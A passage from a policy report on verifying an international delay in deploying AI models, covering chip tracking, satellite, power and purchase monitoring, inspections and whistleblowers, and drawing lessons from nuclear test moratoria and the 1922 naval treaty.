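Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes another, with 16 H100 chips in a government-funded research institute. The startup wants to verify where the chips are, how their operators use them and which model they have loaded. Identifying the loaded model matters most for verifying a deployment delay. Over 18 months, Lucid will build and repair the system while the institute's experts try to defeat it. Lucid will not see their test plan in advance, and the partners have committed to publishing failures as well as successes. The startup also offers researchers a test site in Sunnyvale, California, but the site has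 only one cabinet, and Lucid's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* does not guarantee that it will contain AI chips.

The results published so far cover separate parts, such as Cankaya's exact re-running and Amodo's memory wipes. According to Lucid, a progress review by Amodo found that the basic algorithms had advanced well, but work on physical security, installing taps reliably and protecting the computers that re-run requests was not on track. Hostile testing of re-running had not started.

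Lucid hopes to estimate computing from power use with an error of at most 10%. At a site with 10,000 chips, an error that large could hide the work of 1,000 of them, enough to run 62 copies of the 2-trillion-weight model. Power readings would therefore help a verifier notice a large secret project at a declared site, but only re-running could find a small one. Lucid says that its system is not good enough for a treaty, that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that it cannot check chips whose owners have neither declared them nor fitted the equipment.

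## Looking for hidden data centres and using human sources

Network taps and re-run requests cover only the chips that a state has declared. To find a delayed model running on undeclared chips, a verifier has to notice that chips are missing, spot the building that houses them or hear from someone who knows. Most research on finding hidden chips concerns secret training, which takes thousands of chips for weeks or months. A state that breaks a deployment delay has already trained its model openly and legally, so it only has to copy the model file to servers it already owns. It may need as few as two servers, perhaps for only a few weeks.

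### Counting chips from factory to data centre

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for data centres. More than 80% of the power that data centres used in 2024 went to work other than AI, so a search would mostly turn up irrelevant sites. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that other steps in the supply chain are even more concentrated. Three companies make the fast memory that these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

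Under this approach, each state reports where its AI chips are and how many each site holds. Inspectors visit the sites and look for a random sample of the listed chips. Owners update the register whenever they sell or move a chip. The verifier can then calculate how many chips are missing:

missing = opening stock + made + imported − exported − scrapped − found at declared sites

If the result were reliably zero, a state would have no chips for a hidden site. But each number in the sum has some error.

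The opening stock is the hardest to establish, because nobody kept a central register as companies bought the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would reduce the number unaccounted for to about a million. Epoch had traced far fewer chips, only 15%, to specific buildings, although it had looked only for large sites.

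New chips are easier to count, but a factory can still hide some. Not every chip on a silicon wafer works, and manufacturers keep the working share secret. If a factory reports that 60% of its chips work when the true share is 63%, it can divert 50,000 chips for every million it declares. A state with a million chips could also falsely report 2% of them as broken each year and keep those 20,000, unless inspectors watch the scrapped chips being destroyed.

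Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest searching customs data for sudden surges in chip imports. This could reveal a state equipping a large secret site, but it would miss someone smuggling in two servers, as well as any chips the state made itself. Futurism's *Manchurian Moves*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, describes Chinese companies that rent data centres full of American-made chips in countries such as Malaysia. A count of the chips inside China would miss these, so the agreement would also have to cover rented chips.

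The most optimistic estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose Plan A proposes a US-Chinese agreement on AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group thinks the two governments could use manufacturers' customer records to find 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of Epoch's total would be about 300,000 chips. Even with only 80 gigabytes of memory each, they could run nearly 8,000 copies of a model with 2 trillion weights. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview about the plan, argues that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That is a good argument about training, but under a deployment delay the open project trains the model and the hidden chips only have to run it.

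MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work says that in-person inspections are possible almost immediately, if states allow them. How quickly inspectors' counts would reveal a diversion depends on the time between visits. If inspectors came every three months, a state could remove servers after one visit, use them for most of that time and return them before the next. Cameras at the doors would make this harder.

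Chips could also report their own location. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within two milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away. But the chip identifies itself with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could have another device answer for the chip. Scher and Thiergart think chips secure enough to prevent this are at least two years away.

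### Seeing a site from outside

Satellites are best at finding large new sites. Epoch AI's *Data centers* estimates the power and computing capacity of data centres from high-resolution satellite images and building permits. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so a verifier that photographed a country every month would probably see such a site long before it began operating.

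Cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings, and it is less distinctive at smaller sites. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the number of copies of the 2-trillion-weight model each site could run, at 38 H100 chips per copy.

| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Copies of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
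| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers, unusual on so small a building | 263 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 26 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 2 |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that data centres can be reliably detected only above about 10 megawatts. They base this on a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. In its test, the program recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones, which were between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. They acknowledge that this is a single public study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

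Searching a whole country for a data centre is harder than recognising one in a picture. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch warns that its database may lack many sites below 100 megawatts, even though nobody is trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

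Infrared images could reveal a disguised data centre by its heat. Wasil and colleagues consider this method particularly promising because heat is hard to mask, but they note that a state could put the site underground or pump the heat into a large body of water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines the extreme case of a data centre on the seabed. It finds that heat sensors would be unlikely to detect the site unless the water were shallow and calm. The best time to find it would be during construction, because satellites can watch the shipyards that build the hulls and only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables.

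Teague and colleagues nevertheless think that a state is more likely to hide a site underground or inside an industrial building than on the seabed, mainly because maintenance is difficult there. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run about once every three hours, and engineers can't easily replace a cable on the seabed. But maintenance matters much less for running a finished model, since a fault in one small group of chips stops only one copy. Microsoft kept a sealed capsule with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years, and fewer than 1% failed. The capsule contained no AI chips, but its 240 kilowatts would power about six copies of the 2-trillion-weight model.

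Electricity records have similar limits. AI chips that run day and night draw a steady load, while most commercial buildings use less at night. A power company can see a 10-megawatt load, but paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines can look much the same. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could hide a site with 5,000 H100s, which uses about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes.

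A foreign verifier would also need the power company's cooperation or a spy inside it. With either, the verifier might notice a new load within weeks. It would notice nothing if the state replaced older servers with AI servers in an existing building, or used its own generator. The US Navy, for example, has at least 100 reactors on its ships, each able to supply tens of megawatts or more.

### Following the purchases

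Building a data centre also creates records of orders for chips, transformers and cooling equipment. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks flag unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they already report suspicious payments to the US Treasury. Officials might follow up with checks like those of the State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which vets buyers of American arms before shipment and checks afterwards whether the goods reached the declared user.

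*AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes pooling such records, by analogy with anti-money laundering (AML). An analyst might then notice that a company with no known data centre had bought chips, chillers and a large power connection in the same year, even if no single record looked suspicious. The post mentions a tool that searches Ukraine's public procurement website to estimate how much computing power the country has.

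If the buyer were careless, this method could find a site of any size months before it opened. But a government can hide its purchases behind shell companies or leave them out of public records. For a short breach, it may not need to buy anything. If an army already owns 200 AI servers for analysing images and uses two of them for six weeks to run a model whose deployment is supposed to be delayed, there will be no order, delivery or new power line to find.

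### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site the other state has not declared. It can find even two servers if the verifier knows where to look. Baker and colleagues therefore treat such inspections as a supplement to other methods, which must first identify a suspect site.

Fast inspections matter more for AI than for most weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state gets at least 12 hours' notice before challenge inspectors reach its border, and may then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. A state cannot thoroughly clean up a chemical plant in those five days, but it could easily erase a model and move two servers elsewhere.

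Inspectors could prove a breach more easily if the agreement also banned undeclared chips. They would only have to show that a server was missing from the register, not that it had run the waiting model. An operator that erased the weights would still have to remove the hardware, and even then, a room with new cabling and far too much cooling would justify more questions. The state could also refuse entry, particularly to a military base. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal itself as a breach. But a state might accept that breach to hide the one the inspectors suspect, and a state with nothing to hide might also refuse to let a rival into a military headquarters.

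### What insiders could reveal

Data centre staff can know which model the chips are running, which satellites cannot see. Wasil and colleagues point to the American programme that rewards people who report financial fraud with 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three whistleblowers shared $83 million for revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, which led to a $415 million settlement in 2016. That programme protects people who report a company to their own government, but someone who reports their government to a rival may face prison for espionage.

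A programme for an AI agreement would need much stronger protection. Scher and Thiergart propose guarantees of asylum and reporting channels that work even under intense state surveillance. Baker and colleagues add regular face-to-face meetings between employees and the verifier, so that a government cannot simply block the channel. If everyone has to attend, attendance does not mark anyone as an informer. Baker and colleagues would also let employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has told the verifier. This matters for a deployment delay because an engineer may know a model only by its code name and not know that it was supposed to stay unused until 30 May.

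Interviews can draw information from people who do not intend to give it. An inspector might ask twenty engineers separately which model they used on 10 April and look for contradictions. Scher and Thiergart propose holding the interviews in neutral places, with guarantees of safety. The inspector would also need a complete staff list and the right to choose whom to question; otherwise the state could send only people who knew nothing. Staff who do know something can agree on a story beforehand, and no lie detector is reliable enough to establish whether they are telling the truth.

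Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other state's permission by recruiting an official, intercepting messages or breaking into a laboratory's network. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. But an agency may be unable to show its evidence without exposing the source. Other governments then have to take its word, and the accused state can say the charge is fabricated.

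All three methods work better when more people know the secret. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors whom developers listed for earlier models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If each person who knew about a breach had a 0.5% chance of revealing it during the wait, independently of the others, the chance of the secret coming out would be nearly 100% with 1,254 people, 76% with 287 and 6% with a dozen.

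However, these staff counts, which are relevant to secret training, overstate how many people could report a breach of a delay. Hundreds of people can build the model without doing anything wrong. Only those who use it before the delay ends, or who know that someone copied it, would have anything to report, and automation may reduce their number further. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring AI agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove this behaviour from its agents, but the people who removed it would then know about the planned violation.

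### Combining weak sources

No single method has to be reliable if several can catch the same breach. Wasil and colleagues compare the methods to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. Suppose a verifier relies on satellite images, purchase records, whistleblowers and an intelligence agency, and each has a 30% chance of detecting a breach. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

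1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%

One secrecy measure can defeat several sources at once, though. If the state runs the model in an existing bunker, on servers the army already owns, with a dozen vetted users, satellite images will show no construction, purchase records will contain nothing new, and there will probably be no whistleblower. The verifier would then have only its intelligence agency to rely on, and a 30% chance of detection.

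Hiding a data centre can also create evidence. A state that digs a new bunker needs builders and electricians, some of whom may talk, though a state that already has a suitable bunker avoids this risk. Baker and colleagues note that a state hiding a data centre underwater might have to hire one of the few companies with the necessary experience.

False alarms reduce the value of the evidence further. Suppose each source also has a 5% chance of reporting a breach when there is none. With four sources, an honest state would face at least one false report in 19% of waiting periods. If the verifier initially put the chance of cheating at 10%, a report from one particular source would raise it to only 40%. A second source that independently reported the same breach would raise it to 80%.

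The verifier could therefore wait for two sources to agree before making an accusation. False accusations would fall to 1.4% of honest waiting periods, but the chance of catching a real breach would fall too:

| Sources still working | At least one reports the breach | At least two report it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76% | 35% |
| 3 | 66% | 22% |
| 2 | 51% | 9% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

A sensible compromise is to treat one report as grounds for a challenge inspection and two as grounds for an accusation. The verifier would have to make sure that the two reports did not come from the same informant by different routes.

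The period the 30% covers also matters. If each source has a 30% chance of finding a secret site over a year, and the chance is spread evenly, it has only about an 8% chance in any 90 days. All four together would then have about a 30% chance of finding the breach during the 90-day wait. If a loss four times the gain makes cheating unattractive once the chance of discovery exceeds 25%, four working sources would be just enough to deter it, but one would be too few.

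### Large breaches and small ones

Some advocates think hiding a violation would be extremely hard. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors working beside laboratory staff, questioning them and examining the hardware. It compares an unapproved training run to an aircraft trying to take off without the control tower noticing. The comparison is plausible for a company that gives its whole research staff access to a model awaiting deployment. The company would need at least hundreds of chips, and hundreds of people would know. People at AI laboratories do talk, as Axios' November report on unreleased models showed.

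This evidence comes from American companies whose employees spoke in peacetime about matters that were mostly not state secrets, so it is a weaker guide to Chinese laboratories or to a programme that the American or Chinese government had classified. Governments have kept much larger projects hidden for years, as North Korea did with uranium enrichment.

Almost every method in this section fails against a small military or intelligence unit, because the unit needs too few chips for their absence to show up in the count, too little power for a satellite or an electricity company to detect, and too few people for a leak to be likely. An agency that already had a spy in the unit might still find out. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors can enter them without seeing other secrets. That would make it easier for both states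 to open their large data centres to inspectors, but it would not give either state access to two servers inside a military base.

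## Nuclear test moratoria

States have checked each other's promises to wait before, during moratoria on nuclear testing. In a test moratorium, a state promises not to explode nuclear weapons for a time, usually by declaration rather than treaty. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain observed one from 1958 to 1961, the Soviet Union observed another alone from 1985 to 1987, and the five largest nuclear powers have observed national moratoria since the 1990s. In each case, rivals had to judge whether a test had taken place on territory they mostly could not enter.

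### The pause of 1958 to 1961

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests, which put pressure on the United States to do the same. Before deciding, President Dwight Eisenhower wanted scientists from both sides to work out whether anyone could monitor a ban. The scientists met in Geneva that summer and concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons (National Security Archive, 2003). They did not settle who would staff the posts or how an international body would decide that a suspicious tremor called for an on-site inspection.

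The day after the scientists finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year from 31 October if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three states rushed to carry out more tests in September and October, and the Soviet Union carried out two more in early November. None of them then tested a nuclear weapon for almost three years. The first year and a short extension ran out at the end of 1959, after which the moratorium had no end date and no agreed notice period. Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to announce any resumption in advance, and the Soviet government said it would not test unless the Western powers did.

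Nobody built the 170 posts, because the negotiators could not agree on inspections. The United States asked for 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, enough to sample about a fifth of the unexplained tremors there, and later offered to accept 12. The Soviet Union would not accept more than three. In 1961 it also demanded a three-person administration for the control body, which would have let it block any inspection. Khrushchev regarded the inspectors as spies and wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Each side therefore relied on its national technical means.

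Those means could not rule out secret tests. American critics of the pause worked out ways to hide an explosion, such as setting it off in a large underground cavity. By July 1961, a Gallup poll had found that respondents favored resuming American tests by more than two to one. In August, a panel of scientists told President John F. Kennedy that the Soviet Union could have tested in secret, but that there was no evidence either way. When the Soviet foreign minister asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk whether he thought the Russians were testing, Rusk replied that a negative was always hard to prove. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle 1985), an official American history by a scientist who helped run the tests, describes both episodes.

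The suspicion that the Soviet Union was testing in secret seems to have been wrong. Russia's 1996 list of Soviet tests includes none between November 1958 and September 1961. But the Soviet Union had no way to show this at the time, and American doubts weakened support for the pause anyway.

### Experiments too small to notice

The United States, meanwhile, was carrying out nuclear experiments that the Soviet Union could not detect. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) traces them to June 1959, when scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory found that some new bombs might produce a nuclear explosion if an accident set off their conventional explosives at a single point. To test this, the laboratory proposed to fire the bombs with most of the uranium or plutonium removed, then add a little more each time until a chain reaction just began to grow.

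Eisenhower approved the experiments on the understanding that none would release more nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive. Los Alamos was told that this was "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium. Between January 1960 and the end of the moratorium, Los Alamos carried out 35 experiments, and the Livermore laboratory conducted a smaller number in Nevada. The most powerful Los Alamos experiment released the energy of 0.4 pounds of explosive. Officials planned to keep an announcement ready, but almost nobody outside Los Alamos noticed the programme until Eisenhower's science adviser described it in a 1976 memoir.

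The smallest underground test that the Geneva network was meant to detect reliably would have been more than 25 million times as powerful as these experiments. The experiments had a good purpose, and one may have prevented a disaster when the explosives in a modified bomb later went off in a crash at Palomares, Spain, without causing a nuclear explosion. But the United States had decided alone and in secret what counted as a test, and it could change that definition. On 7 August 1961, Kennedy approved raising the limit for laboratory experiments to one ton, according to the U.S. State Department's *August 1961*, a list of documents from that month. That was about 2,000 times the earlier limit.

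A government could make the same kind of secret ruling about what counts as testing an AI model, so Version B of the example rule would need a definition that both states accept beforehand.

### A resumption prepared in secret

On 5 July 1961 Khrushchev told Chen Yi, China's deputy premier, that the Soviet leadership had decided to test again. He expected the scientists to be ready in six weeks to two months. He planned to announce the decision shortly before the tests and blame the "imperialists". Until then it had to stay "strictly secret", according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of a Conversation between N. S. Khrushchev and Chen Yi* (1961). In late July he told Kennedy's disarmament adviser, John McCloy, that his scientists were pressing him to test but that he had so far put off the decision.

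The first public sign came on 28 August, when Soviet radio warned aircraft to stay out of an area over Siberia. That same day, the American negotiator in Geneva presented two new treaty proposals. Two days later, at 7 p.m. Washington time, Moscow announced that it would resume testing. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, the US government had learned of the announcement through intelligence channels only shortly beforehand. The first bomb exploded on 1 September, less than two days after the announcement and 58 days after Khrushchev's conversation with Chen Yi.

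American analysts misdated the Soviet decision to resume testing even after the tests had begun. The U.S. State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), written a week after the first explosion, dated the decision to "probably in late July" and said that contingency preparations at the test sites had been under way for many months. The analysts attributed the decision partly to the West's firmness over Berlin. Khrushchev likewise defended the tests to India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, as an answer to Western military measures, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961). But Kennedy announced his main military build-up on 25 July, almost three weeks after Khrushchev had told Chen Yi that the decision was made.

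Preparing for tests did not break the moratorium, which covered only explosions, and American officials were preparing too. In June 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission's Nevada managers authorised work on tunnels for possible weapons tests and charged it to Vela Uniform, a research programme on detecting underground explosions. A Soviet spy who saw the digging could have mistaken it for research on verification. One general warned that disclosure of the work might suggest the United States was not negotiating in good faith.

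The Soviet Union was better prepared than the United States to resume testing. It carried out 45 tests in 65 days, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons. The United States held an underground test within two weeks, but it had dismantled most of its testing organisation during the pause and did not test in the atmosphere until the following April. The state that had given up more of its ability to resume was therefore at a greater disadvantage when the pause ended. Military planners learned to keep test sites ready, which makes the next pause easier to break.

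### The Soviet moratorium of 1985 to 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He promised a five-month pause and invited the United States to join. The Reagan administration refused, saying that it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and could not adequately verify a ban. The experience of 1961 also counted against the offer. In a foreword to Ogle's history written in September 1985, the former weapons laboratory director John Foster mentioned the new Soviet pause and recalled Kennedy's warning about being fooled twice. Foster thought Americans were too constrained to prepare for tests in secret, although Ogle's chapters describe them doing so.

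Gorbachev extended the pause to March 1986, then to August, and then to the end of the year. In December the Soviet government said it would test again after the first American test of 1987. The United States tested on 3 February and the Soviet Union on 26 February, ending a pause of almost 19 months. This time the Soviet Union had announced its condition for resuming two months ahead, and the American test that met it was easy to detect.

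During the pause, on 28 May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. Diplomats had failed to get such an agreement in 1961. The main Soviet site was near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the stations were meant to show that verification was no obstacle to a moratorium or a ban. They would also improve estimates of the power of each side's tests. In September 1987, American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical explosions near Semipalatinsk to measure how well the stations could detect them.

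*Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the project by Амрамина and Пилипенко, credits it with getting stalled government talks moving and helping to show that American accusations about oversized Soviet tests were mistaken. van der Vink and Paine go further and argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainty in seismic measurements as a fatal flaw. Ogle's account of 1961 offers some support for this. In it, Livermore scientists who had stressed how easily the Soviet Union could test underground later insisted that underground tests were not good enough for the United States. Although the project could remove a technical objection, the Reagan administration still did not want to stop testing.

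The stations also covered only one of the two main Soviet test sites. On 1 August 1986 seismologists recorded a disturbance near the other, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, where earthquakes are rare. Smith, in *Geosciences*, reports that records from the region were not enough to tell whether it was an explosion, and that those from more distant stations later showed it was an earthquake. If the United States had joined the moratorium, the earthquake could have caused a crisis.

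### Listening for explosions since the 1990s

The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. On 10 September 1996 the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. The treaty has 179 ratifications, according to *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. It is still not in force because every state on a list of 44 must ratify it first. The United States and China have never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. These three refrain from testing mainly because of their own policies, which each can change.

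The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but its monitoring network already operates. The network will have 337 facilities when complete, including stations that detect waves in the ground, sea and air, and others that sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Seismologists can usually distinguish a large explosion from an earthquake because an explosion pushes outwards in all directions, while an earthquake makes rocks slide past each other and sends out stronger sideways waves. Detecting radioactive gas can then confirm that the explosion was nuclear.

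Small explosions are harder. For an underground explosion in hard rock, seismologists estimate the magnitude *m* from the yield *Y* in kilotons with a formula such as

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

Exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling, can make the seismic waves up to about 70 times smaller, which reduces the measured magnitude by up to about 1.85.

| Underground explosion | Approximate magnitude |
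|---|---|
| 5 kilotons, the Geneva experts' limit for 90% detection | 5.0 |
| 500 tons, roughly what today's network can reliably detect | 4.2 |
| 1 kiloton in a large cavity | 2.6 |
| 1 ton, the limit Kennedy approved for experiments | 2.2 |
| 0.4 pounds, the largest Los Alamos experiment | Below 0 |

About 13,000 earthquakes a year have magnitudes between 4 and 5, but more than a million have magnitudes between 2 and 3, so a very small test is fainter and hidden among far more natural events. Close to a station, the network can detect explosions much smaller than 500 tons. Inspections could settle some doubtful cases, but they may begin only once the treaty is in force. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, practised an inspection in Namibia by looking for planted evidence of an imaginary test. Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation,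 described the exercise in Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

A later false alarm began on 16 August 1997, when seismologists recorded another event near Novaya Zemlya. A Pentagon official said it had "explosive characteristics", according to Kudrik (1997). Russia replied that it was observing its moratorium. Seismologists later located the event under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site, and the US government accepted in November that it was not a nuclear explosion. If a verifier took as long to clear up an alarm raised on the first day of a 90-day deployment delay, it would finish shortly before the delay ended.

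Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure of the test-ban network and no clear violation of a test-ban treaty. This is an impressive record for explosions large enough to matter in developing a new type of hydrogen bomb, but it is weaker evidence about smaller tests, because verifiers who missed one would not know they had failed.

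### The dispute over very small tests

The 1996 treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States interprets it as forbidding any self-sustaining chain reaction. Some of the Los Alamos experiments would violate the treaty under that interpretation, although Thorn and Westervelt argue that none was a nuclear explosion. They would use the term only when the nuclear material releases about as much energy per gram as ordinary high explosive. In the late 1970s, US officials negotiating an earlier ban decided to propose allowing experiments with yields of up to 100 pounds of TNT equivalent. A seismologist monitoring from outside a state could not tell which of these definitions it was following.

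On 30 October 2025 President Trump said he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Days later he accused Russia and China of testing secretly. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned American tests would not involve nuclear explosions, and Vladimir Putin told Russian officials to draw up proposals for possible test preparations. Russia and China denied the accusation (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

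In February 2026 the State Department official Thomas DiNanno made the more specific charge that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and used decoupling to hide it. China denied this. Another US official gave the event's magnitude as 2.75. Floyd said that the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, too weak for anyone to establish their cause from its data alone. Under the formula above, a magnitude of 2.75 could mean 5 tons of explosive packed tightly into rock or 1.6 kilotons in a large cavity. The event could also have been a small earthquake. The seismic evidence therefore neither proves nor refutes the American charge, and the US government has not published enough other evidence for outsiders to decide.

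On 30 September 2026, American scientists set off conventional explosives underground to learn how to better detect low-yield nuclear tests, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the alleged Chinese tests. By mid-November none of the three powers had openly resumed nuclear explosions, but Floyd said he was alarmed that states were even considering it. Kommersant reports that Russia blames the United States both for the treaty's failure to enter into force and for the current doubt about the moratorium.

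### Large explosions, small tests and AI models

External release of an AI model resembles a large nuclear explosion, because a rival can detect and date it from outside. Version A of the example rule could therefore work with national monitoring alone, as the test moratoria did for large explosions. Internal deployment is like the experiments at Los Alamos, which went on undetected for more than a year and a half because they produced no signal that a rival could recognise from abroad.

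But the comparison is too favorable to Version B. A nuclear test loses most of its value to a weapons laboratory if it is very small. Thorn and Westervelt say that hydronuclear experiments can contribute "essentially nothing" to the design of new boosted weapons, the compact type on which modern arsenals depend. A test-ban verifier can therefore miss the smallest explosions without missing much that would change the military balance. But a model is just as capable when its owner secretly runs a single copy, and that copy could be enough to find a serious flaw in a rival's software.

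Sudden resumption is also easier with AI. Khrushchev's scientists needed about two months after the decision to resume testing, and they had to move bombs, aircraft and crews, which gave American intelligence a chance to notice. Under Version B, a developer can have the finished model installed and passing its tests on the first day of the wait, and can then start real work with one instruction. A rival would gain little from watching for preparations, because they would already be complete for legitimate reasons. Version C makes the owner somewhat less ready, because it would have to ask another party for its part of the key, and asking early would reveal the owner's intention.

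The two kinds of promise also have almost opposite aims. A test moratorium stops a state from learning about new weapons but lets it keep thousands of old ones ready for use. A deployment delay lets the owner test its new model but not use the results of the model's work. A verifier of a test ban can therefore treat any nuclear explosion as a breach, while an inspector under Version B who finds the waiting model running still has to find out why it is running.

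The closest precedent for checking internal deployment is the Semipalatinsk stations, where a state let its rival's scientists put instruments beside its most secret site. Network taps would need the same kind of permission from the state. Baker is encouraged that the strongest nuclear monitoring systems all grew out of weaker ones. Baker also expects AI agreements to face obstacles that arms control has already overcome, provided that researchers first develop secure ways to inspect chips. However, this argument concerns training on thousands of chips, and a copied model can run in any room with two servers. Inspectors might therefore not know where to put their instruments, as the scientists at Semipalatinsk did because a nuclear test site needs a large area of empty land with deep shafts.

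## Fixed-term limits and freezes, and how they ended

The nuclear test pauses rested mostly on declarations that a government could withdraw at any time. States have also signed agreements that froze part of an arms programme until a set date or event, and these are closer in form to a deployment delay. Six such agreements, made between 1922 and 2015, range from a naval treaty with no inspections to nuclear deals with inspectors on site every day. The agreements with stricter checks did not reliably last longer.

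### Battleships, 1921 to 1936

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were in an expensive race to build battleships, the long-range strategic weapons of the day. At a conference in Washington that November, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed scrapping many of them. *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), an essay by the arms control scholar Michael Krepon, estimates that the United States eventually gave up 771,000 tons of large warships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000.

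The three powers signed the treaty with France and Italy in February 1922. Its text, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), forbade all five to lay down new battleships before 12 November 1931, apart from two British ships and some French and Italian replacements. Each power had to tell the others promptly when it authorised, laid down and completed a replacement ship, and how big the ship was. No clause allowed shipyard inspections. In 1930 the powers agreed in London to lay down almost no replacements before the end of 1936, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

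No power built a secret battleship. The hull alone took a year or more in a large shipyard, where foreign naval attachés had a fair chance of hearing about it. But the treaty counted only ships above 10,000 tons or with guns above 8 inches as battleships, and it allowed any number of smaller ones, so navies built cruisers up to those limits. The ten-year holiday stopped the most expensive part of the race, but competition moved into cruisers and submarines. Krepon calls the holiday "a fiction" for that reason, which is too harsh given what it did stop.

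Japan and Italy also broke the 10,000-ton limit. Several of their cruisers were well over it, which foreigners could not easily tell by looking at them. The British got good evidence that the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* was too heavy only in 1936, when an accident forced it into Gibraltar for repairs.

Japan ended the treaty by following its rules. The treaty was to run until 31 December 1936 and continue after that unless a member had given two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. Saito explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted to abolish fixed ratios between navies and had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed. He added that Japan had "no intention whatever to proceed to naval aggrandisement". Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December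 29, 1934*, expressed regret but accepted that "any nation has the right not to renew a treaty". An American official made the same point in a telegram in the files of the U.S. Department of State, and added that Japan's illegal act was violating a different treaty, the Nine-Power Treaty on China.

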